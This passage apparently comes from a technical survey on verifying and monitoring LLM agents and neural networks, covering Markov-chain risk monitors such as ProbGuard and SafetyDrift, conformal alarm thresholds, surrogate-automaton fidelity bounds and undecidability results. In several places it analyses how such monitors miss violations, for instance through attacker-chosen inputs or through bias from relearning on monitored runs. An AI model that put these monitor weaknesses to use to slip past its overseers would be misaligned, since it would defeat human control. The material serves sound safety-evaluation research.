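Thirty runs per scenario are far too few for a guarantee, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge. They apply the sampling bounds of Bazille and colleagues with a permitted error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence. For a single property, the driving scenarios would need between 185 and 1,016 runs. For a stronger guarantee covering many properties at once, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000. The stronger guarantee is unattainable for driving because the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9 percent of steps. None of the chains in the experiments had enough data to satisfy these bounds, although the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard as applying such bounds to its warnings.

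Even 1,016 runs would guarantee the accuracy of the estimated risk only at the start of a run, but a monitor relies on the risk from later states. An error of 0.1 is also as large as the risk that a threshold of 0.9 permits.

With so little data, smoothing alone can trigger an alarm. Suppose the recorded runs left a state three times, and the analyst allows four possible successors, one of them unsafe. Even if no run moved to the unsafe successor, smoothing with a constant of 1 gives it a probability of 1/7. The probability of staying safe is then at most 0.86, so a monitor with θ = 0.9 halts the agent. This may explain some of the drop in completed tasks at the strictest setting.

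### States that leave out the past

In a Markov chain, the future depends only on the current abstract state, and ProbGuard derives its predicates from the rule. In the running example, the rule distinguishes "pending" from "clear" but does not count the other actions since the last read. A chain with a single "pending" state, even one learned from unlimited random sessions, would put the risk at 1/32 at every pending moment. That is correct immediately after a read, but after two other actions the true risk is 11/32, so the monitor would underestimate it elevenfold when a warning was most useful. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results and say that the sampling bounds do not cover it.

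*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested the assumption on a similar monitor for agents that use office and software tools. The monitor's states record the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules reduce the 60 combinations to five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An irreversible network action after the agent has read sensitive data counts as a violation, whatever the message contains. Dhodapkar and Pishori learned a separate chain for each of four task categories from 285 training runs. Nearly all the runs are presumably similar in style, because one model, Claude Sonnet, produced them.

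The current risk level predicted the next one correctly in 75.3 percent of cases, and the last three levels together did so in 83.6 percent. A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption. Even so, a monitor that used only the current level and one that used the last two both detected 94.7 percent of violations in the 72 test runs and raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of the safe ones. The one-level monitor warned of violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead.

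The task categories explain why the extra memory made no difference. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs in the two technical categories did. A monitor that ignored the agent's behaviour and flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would have caught 96.8 percent of violations and raised false alarms on 11.7 percent of safe runs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the chains add any predictive information beyond the task label.

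Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent would eventually violate the rule if it ran unsupervised. They get this result because their chain has no state for a finished task, so a run can end only in "violated". Their monitor avoids the problem by computing the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

Chains of this kind also rely on the monitor observing its predicates correctly, but a detector of personal data, for example, sometimes fails. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the detectors' errors are related. If a leak requires two detectors to fail and each fails in 5 percent of cases, the probability of a leak is 0.25 percent if they fail independently, but 5 percent if they always fail together.

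### After the monitor intervenes

The chain describes how the agent behaved without a monitor. After a warning is added to the prompt, the agent may change its plan while the abstract state stays the same. The monitor will then keep reporting the old risk and may repeat a warning the agent has already acted on.

When the monitor halts a run, nobody learns how that run would have ended. If an engineer later relearns the chain from monitored runs, the violations that the monitor prevented are missing from the counts. The estimated risk falls and the monitor halts fewer runs, although the agent is as dangerous as before. ProbGuard avoids this problem because its chain stays fixed during deployment, but a fixed chain also doesn't reflect changes in the agent, such as a new model or tool. Periodically running the agent in a simulator without the monitor would supply new data without this bias.

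*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates its model during operation. It learns a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of tool from the tool's uncertain result, and repeatedly checks this model with Storm. Developers have to define the states by hand. Koohestani demonstrates the system on an agent that repairs software bugs, but he reports no detection or false-alarm rates.

Its successor, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), also learns the states, using a decision tree that groups logged situations by the tool the agent calls next. This needs no labelled failures, but a safe and a dangerous situation can end up in the same state if the agent calls the same tool in both. Koohestani and colleagues tested it on a simple program that reads and writes files, with 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 runs that contained artificial anomalies. It detected runs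 of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but raised many false alarms for the latter. As a remedy, they plan to split a state whenever the model checker's counterexample matches no recorded run, but have not implemented this yet.

Their prototype computes the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure. Both figures assume that the agent chooses the most favourable tool at every step. An alarm based on them sounds only when failure is likely even with the best choices, which is late for a safety monitor. A cautious design would use the highest possible probability of failure instead.

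### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold without assuming that the risk score is an accurate probability. Suppose an engineer has 50 recorded unsafe runs, each with a risk score, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If a new unsafe run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the run only if its score is among the five lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 5/51, or 9.8 percent. With 50 runs, the lowest bound possible is 1/51, or about 2 percent, unless the monitor raises an alarm on every run.

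*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies this approach to aircraft. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares it with recorded failures. In tests on 500 trajectories, monitors trained on 50 unsafe runs each missed fewer failures than the bound allowed. The bound limits only missed failures, not false alarms, so a monitor that always sounds the alarm would satisfy it.

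For robots, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) bounds the opposite error, false alarms. It calibrates a time-dependent threshold on successful runs so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs triggers an alarm. The guarantee again requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones, so it holds only approximately for tasks that were not in the calibration data.

The same technique could repair ProbGuard's threshold. An engineer would record 30 safe runs not used to learn the chain, note the lowest safety probability the monitor reported in each, and set θ to the lowest of these values. A new safe run would then trigger a false alarm with probability at most 1/31, or about 3 percent, even if the chain's probabilities were wrong. This guarantee would cover only the first alarm, because after an intervention the run no longer resembles the recorded ones. It also would not cover how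 many violations the monitor catches or how early it catches them.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) learns from labelled failures and scores an agent's run after every step without calling a language model. With thresholds fixed in advance, it reports the lead time of its warnings, the share of failures it catches and the false alarms it raises. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites *PrefixGuard*'s results on four agent benchmarks as evidence that a monitor can rank runs well and still fail to give useful first alerts at a low false-alarm rate.

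## What the fidelity of a surrogate implies for its verdicts

A verdict about a surrogate applies to the network only to the extent that the two behave alike. Fidelity measures this similarity, but there are several ways to compute it, and the same percentage can support very different conclusions. An engineer who deploys the surrogate in place of the network avoids this problem, but anyone else has to work out what a given level of fidelity implies about the network.

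### Measures of agreement

*Per-step agreement* is the share of steps at which the surrogate's output matches the network's after the same history. *Whole-sequence agreement* is the share of sequences on which the two match at every step or, if the network gives only one answer per sequence, on that answer. For models that output probabilities, the usual measure is a distance between their distributions.

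If the two models agree at each step with probability 99 percent, independently of the other steps, they agree throughout a 100-step sequence with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. This result depends heavily on independence. If the models disagreed at every step of one sequence in 100 and nowhere else, per-step and whole-sequence agreement would both be 99 percent. If they disagreed at exactly one step in every sequence, per-step agreement would still be 99 percent, but whole-sequence agreement would be zero.

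To compare the probabilities from two models, Agarwal and colleagues add up |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)| over all sequences *x*, where *P* and *Q* are the models' distributions. Half of this sum is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of sequences. The forbidden sequences are one such set, so the error in the probability of a violation is at most the total variation.

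*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) also studies the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give any single text. This distance is much less useful for safety. Suppose no text's probability differs by more than one in a million between the two models. If there are 500,000 harmful texts, one model could still produce a harmful text half the time and the other never.

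Small per-step differences between two models' distributions also accumulate. If their next-symbol distributions never differ by more than 0.01 in total variation, their distributions over 100-step sequences can differ by up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. For a Markov chain that runs until it reaches a target, the conditioning described earlier determines how much such errors grow.

### A bound on violation rates

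Suppose that the network and the surrogate read sequences from the same distribution. Let *v*_N be the probability that the network violates the rule, *v*_S the probability that the surrogate does, and *d* the probability that they disagree. On a sequence where they agree, either both violate the rule or neither does. Every violation by the network is therefore also a violation by the surrogate or a disagreement, so *v*_N ≤ *v*_S + *d*. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives *v*_S ≤ *v*_N + *d*, and together

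|*v*_N − *v*_S| ≤ *d*

If a model checker finds that the surrogate never violates the rule, the network's violation rate is at most *d*, the rate at which the two disagree. A fidelity of 99 percent therefore limits violations to 1 percent of sequences but cannot rule out violations at lower rates. The guarantee of property-directed verification is a one-sided version of this bound, with the surrogate's violation rate *v*_S equal to zero. When a network's outputs influence its later inputs, as in a controller, *d* must be the probability of any disagreement during a run, because one different action can change the rest of the run.

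An analyst who doesn't know where the disagreements lie can't improve on the bound, as the screening network shows. L\*'s three-state hypothesis is identical to the specification, and the network's only fault is that it passes some unapproved sends, so every disagreement between the hypothesis and the network is a violation. On sequences of four symbols, the two disagree only on roos (a read, two other actions and a send). The surrogate's fidelity on these sequences is 99.6 percent, but it misses every violation.

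A larger example shows what happens between the extremes. Suppose that a network processes 100,000 sequences and violates the rule on 100 of them. A surrogate gives the wrong answer about the rule on 1,000 sequences, so its fidelity is 99 percent. The result depends on which sequences it gets wrong:

| Sequences the surrogate gets wrong | Violations detected | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
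|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 violations and 900 others | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0% |
| 1% of violations and 1% of others | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| No violations and 1,000 others | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 9% |

The surrogate's errors are ten times as common as the network's violations, so at best only one alarm in eleven is correct. A surrogate used to detect violations needs an error rate well below the violation rate.

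Showing that the error rate is this low takes a large sample. By the formula for error-free samples, an analyst needs ln(20)/0.0001, or about 30,000 sequences with no disagreements, to show with 95 percent confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the sample contains one disagreement, the analyst needs about 47,000 sequences. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the surrogate in the example would make about ten errors, so it would detect at least 90 of the 100 violations and raise at most ten false alarms. Even with no disagreements, thirty recorded runs, the number used for each of ProbGuard's chains, would show only that the rate is below about 10 percent.

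The same 30,000 sequences could also test the network directly, without a surrogate. If the network violated the rule on none of them, its violation rate would be below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. The surrogate has an advantage when there are many rules, because a bound on *d* covers all of them at once, including rules written later, whereas each direct test has its own 5 percent chance of passing a network that it should fail.

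### Which sequences the sample contains

Measured fidelity applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. Analysts use random strings, held-out test data or recordings from deployment, while an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. The three-state surrogate of the screening network has a different fidelity for each. The table compares three sources of 20-symbol sequences. Its last column shows, among sessions that contain an unapproved send, the share in which the network passes the first such send. The surrogate predicts that the network blocks all of these sends.

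| Source of the sequences | Surrogate and network agree throughout | First unapproved send passes |
|---|---|---|
| All four symbols equally likely | 95.0% | 6% |
| Quiet office: 97% other actions, 1% each of the rest | 98.8% | 77% |
| Attacker who performs two other actions between reading and sending | 0% | 100% |

Fidelity is higher in the quiet office than on random strings because reads and sends are rarer there. But the fault is far more dangerous there, because the network forgets a read after two other actions, and at least two usually come between a read and a later send. An analyst who compared only the fidelity figures would conclude that the surrogate suits the office better.

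If no sequence is more than *c* times as likely in deployment as in the sample, the disagreement rate in deployment is at most *c* times the rate in the sample. When the sample consists of random strings, *c* is usually enormous. Under uniform sampling, any particular 20-symbol sequence has a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion. A routine session of that length that makes up 1 percent of the office's traffic is about 11 billion times as likely in deployment as in the sample, so the limit is too high to be useful.

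Held-out test data resembles deployment more closely, but it can also mislead. Weiss and colleagues cite a network that Gorman and Sproat trained in 2016 to convert written numbers into words. It had an error rate of 0 percent on 22 million training examples and 2.2 million development examples, yet it made occasional errors on a separate test set of 240,000. If the development set had been a fresh sample from the same source as the test set, and the network had made no errors on it, the error rate would have been below 1.4 in a million with 95 percent confidence, and the expected number of test errors would have been at most about a third. Either the sources differed, or selecting the network on the development set made it look better than it was, or the zero was rounded. The same problems can affect a fidelity estimate.

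Sequences in deployment often differ in length from the sampled ones. In earlier experiments that Muškardin and colleagues review, rules extracted from recurrent networks classified longer sequences more accurately than the networks did. This is a problem for an analyst who is checking the network, because the surrogate correctly classifies some long sequences that the network gets wrong, so checking the surrogate can miss those errors.

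An attacker needs to find only one input on which the surrogate and the network disagree, so average fidelity is irrelevant to attacks. Fidelity on ordinary data is evidence only about failures that occur without an attacker.

### A perfect copy of a faulty network

Increasing a surrogate's fidelity brings it closer to the network, even where the network departs from the rule. If L\* finds all four states of the screening network, the surrogate passes roos, just as the network does. A monitor that raised an alarm only when the two disagreed would then never raise one, however many confidential files the assistant leaked. Similarly, a perfect surrogate of the email network described earlier would accept "25.net" as an address.

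Only a comparison with the specification can reveal such errors. An alarm that goes off when the network and the surrogate disagree can instead detect that the network has changed, for instance because somebody has replaced its weights or a memory fault has corrupted them. It would not show whether the new behaviour is better or worse.

An imperfect surrogate may be right where the network is wrong, and their disagreement would then expose a real error. This is most likely when extraction misses a rare fault in the network, as the three-state hypothesis does. But the analyst can't know in advance that the surrogate will be right, and most disagreements may come from ordinary extraction errors.

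### High agreement with the wrong structure

Agreement on the next step can be almost perfect even if a model has none of the right states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. The only rule is that nobody may choose a full column. A model that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

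The remedy comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which also underlies L\*. For any two states in a minimal DFA, some continuation is valid from one but not the other. That continuation may be long, in which case testing only single next symbols can't find it. Vafa and colleagues define the *boundary* between two states as the set of continuations that are valid from only one of them and whose shorter prefixes are all valid from both.

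The boundary between "clear" and "pending" in the confidential-file rule consists of the sequences s, os, oos and so on, in which any number of other actions (o) precede a send (s). After a read, the network correctly blocks s and os but passes all the longer ones. It therefore gets two of the 20 boundary sequences with at most 20 symbols right, or 10 percent, although it agrees with the rule throughout 95 percent of random 20-symbol sequences. A next-step test also fails to separate q1 from q2, because the shortest continuation that separates them, os, has two symbols.

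Vafa and colleagues use the boundary to define two tests. The *compression* test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same true state. The *distinction* test compares the model's boundary with the true one for sequences that lead to different states. Its precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct, and its recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every symbol a probability above 1 percent.

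They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and applied these tests to them. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so the true automaton has about 21 million states. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and one from 91 million random walks.

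| Training data | Next turn legal | Current intersection readable from hidden vector | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for legal turns are rounded, and every model made some errors. The low compression scores mean that when two routes had reached the same place and had the same destination, the models often treated them as if they had reached different places. An extraction algorithm that relied on single-step agreement would merge such routes into one state.

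All three models would have passed a next-turn test on ordinary routes, but that test would have missed the effect of detours. When detours replaced 1 percent of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk model kept 97 percent of its routes valid when detours replaced half of its turns and 74 percent when they replaced three quarters.

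Language models of the time gave similar results on small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged differently what could follow.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, then asked which states models merge. They fine-tuned networks on many small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the true state, and compared the predictions for pairs of new inputs. Networks tended to treat two states alike if the same next moves were legal in both. For example, a network trained to reconstruct the board in the game Othello often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Single-step agreement can't detect this kind of merging. The experiment concerns how networks adapt to new tasks,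 so it is only indirect evidence about the fixed network that an analyst wants to check.

### Map errors or navigation errors

Longer training improves the taxi results without making them perfect. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. All four of their training methods reached 100 percent on the next-turn test, but compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71, and 85 to 95 percent of routes stayed valid when random detours replaced three quarters of the turns.

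The methods ranked differently on compression score and robustness to detours. The method with the lowest compression score (0.32) was slightly more robust to detours (87 percent) than ordinary next-token training (85 percent), which had a compression score of 0.65. A compression score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the relevant behaviour directly.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) explain part of this in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They studied the random-walk model's internals and found that it contains an accurate map after all. They averaged the hidden vectors for each intersection and used the averages to read off the model's current position. For 99.6 percent of intersections, this worked at least 90 percent of the time on new rides. They also edited the hidden vector to move the model's internal position to a different intersection. For 94 percent of the intersections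 they could test, the model then made the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

The model has a map but sometimes misrepresents its own position on it. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the hidden space, so the directions that represent them overlap. Late in a ride and far from the destination, the model represents its position only weakly, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger than the signal for the right one. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but impossible at the real one. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of states in ordinary rides but 5.4 percent in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map.

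Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model's internal position was correct at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs failed on the continuations. When they kept the routes and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the internal position was still correct at the end of both routes in 99.8 percent of cases. Low compression can therefore result from difficult continuations as well as from wrongly separated states. Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout the rides raised the score from 0.524 to 0.691, which supports their explanation.

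This matters for surrogates built from hidden vectors, which can capture what a network represents but miss its failures to use it. An automaton whose states are the model's decoded positions would be close to a perfect street map, which allows no illegal turns, so a model checker would report "satisfied". In the test, however, the network made an illegal turn on 8.5 percent of rides. An error rate of 0.09 percent per move would produce this figure if the rides lasted the maximum of 99 moves and the errors were independent.

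### What no algorithm can decide

An exact equivalence test would remove the need for fidelity estimates, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether two DFAs are equivalent. After a network is updated, an analyst can therefore compare the surrogates of the old and new versions exactly, then run both networks on any sequence where the surrogates disagree.

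Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can decide for every recurrent language model whether it assigns the same probabilities as a given probabilistic automaton, such as a surrogate. The result holds even for simple networks with one hidden layer, exact rational weights and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The proof uses a known construction that makes such a network simulate any computer program. The network's alphabet contains only the letter a. While the simulated program runs, the network gives "another a" and "stop" a probability of one half each, matching a one-state automaton with those fixed probabilities. If the program halts, the network's probabilities change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

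No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata in general, because checking whether the distance is zero would decide whether the two are equivalent. It is also undecidable whether a network gives some sequence in a DFA's language at least a chosen probability. If the DFA describes forbidden sequences, this is the problem a safety check would have to solve.

Limiting the length of the sequences makes the comparison decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is then EXP-hard, so its worst-case running time grows faster than any polynomial. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a program that can only query the network may need about as many queries as there are sequences, since any sequence it skips could be the only violation. Checking all of the screening network's sequences of up to 20 symbols would take 17 days at a million queries per second.

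One positive result applies to networks that are *consistent*, meaning that their probabilities for all finite sequences add up to 1. For such a network, an algorithm can decide whether any single sequence's probability differs by more than *c* between the network and the automaton. It lists sequences until those listed have a total probability of at least 1 − *c* under both models. No remaining sequence can have a probability above *c* under either model, so none can differ by more than *c*. However, the list may be extremely long, and earlier work shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a ReLU network is consistent. The method also tests only the Chebyshev distance, which places no useful limit on the total probability of many forbidden sequences.

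The same question is NP-hard when length is limited, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that this also applies to LSTM and GRU networks and to networks that store numbers with only a few bits. But the network in their proof has no memory, and all the difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow several paths for the same input. The proof therefore doesn't show how hard the comparison is for a deterministic surrogate.

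These theorems rule out a universal equivalence checker, but they still allow a proof for one particular network or a statistical estimate under a stated distribution. An analyst can also obtain a stronger verdict by proving a property weaker than equivalence.

### A surrogate that includes all the network's behaviour

A verdict of "satisfied" carries over to the network if the surrogate accepts every sequence the network accepts. This condition is weaker than equivalence, because the surrogate may also accept other sequences. The condition also involves no sampling distribution.

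To build such a surrogate, an analyst divides the hidden space into cells. For each cell and symbol, a program computes a region guaranteed to contain every vector the network's update could produce, and adds a transition to every cell the region touches. A cell is accepting if the network accepts any vector in it. Every run of the network then has a matching path in the surrogate.

This method requires access to the weights, because observed transitions prove nothing about vectors outside the sample. It can also raise false alarms. Suppose one cell contains the screening network's vectors for both q1 and q2. An o may leave the network in this cell or take it to q0, so the surrogate needs both arrows. The model checker then finds a path for ros, although the network blocks that string. To remove this path, the analyst must split the cell and repeat the computation.

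The number of cells is the main obstacle, as with the grids described earlier. A run may reach only a few cells, but the computed regions can overlap many more. An automaton that accepts everything always meets the condition and takes no effort to build, but it violates every rule that forbids anything. The effort therefore goes into making the surrogate precise enough to pass the check.

The required direction of the inclusion also depends on the rule. Khmelnitsky and colleagues distinguish rules that forbid the network to accept certain sequences from rules that require it to accept them. For a rule that requires acceptance, such as robustness, the surrogate must accept only sequences that the network accepts.

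### Replaying counterexamples

Replaying a counterexample on a classifier takes a single run. In the example with 100,000 sequences and evenly spread errors, 1,098 runs would separate the 99 real violations from the 999 false alarms. But replay can't recover the one violation that the surrogate missed. If all 100 violations were among the surrogate's errors, replay would confirm none of them.

Replay takes more runs when the system is random. If a failure occurs in 1 percent of runs from a given starting point, an analyst needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For an agent or a robot, every run also needs a simulator or a safe copy of the environment, and a replay may fail because of an error in the simulator.

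If a surrogate's alphabet consists of clusters of hidden vectors, its counterexample is a path through clusters, which an analyst can't replay directly on the network. The analyst must search for an input that makes the network follow this path, and there may not be one.

### Measuring fidelity where the rule is at stake

Disagreements on permitted sequences can't hide a violation, so an analyst can concentrate the sample on forbidden ones. Let *f* be the share of forbidden sequences in deployment, and *m* the share of these that the network accepts and the surrogate rejects. The bound then becomes

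*v*_N ≤ *v*_S + *f* *m*

Suppose one sequence in 100 is forbidden and the surrogate satisfies the rule. To limit the network's violation rate to 1 in 10,000, the analyst only needs to show that *m*, the rate of disagreement on forbidden sequences, is below 1 percent. This takes about 300 forbidden sequences without a disagreement, compared with about 30,000 if the analyst tests ordinary sequences.

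The saving requires a way to draw forbidden sequences with the frequencies they have in deployment, and a reliable estimate of *f*. A DFA makes it easy to generate forbidden sequences, but generating realistic ones takes a model of the users or the environment. If the estimate of *f* is ten times too low, the true limit is ten times higher than the calculated one. Since the surrogate rejects every forbidden sequence in this example, each disagreement is a violation by the network, so the test would work equally well without the surrogate.

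The surrogate is more useful for choosing which histories to test. An analyst can collect several histories that lead to each surrogate state and run the network on each history, followed by continuations from the boundary of the rule. This is the compression test with the surrogate in place of the true automaton. It would reveal the state missing from the three-state hypothesis, in which r and ro both lead to "pending" even though the continuation os distinguishes them.

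The analyst still has to decide how long the histories and continuations should be. If the screening network forgot a read after ten other actions instead of two, a test with at most five other actions would reveal no disagreement.
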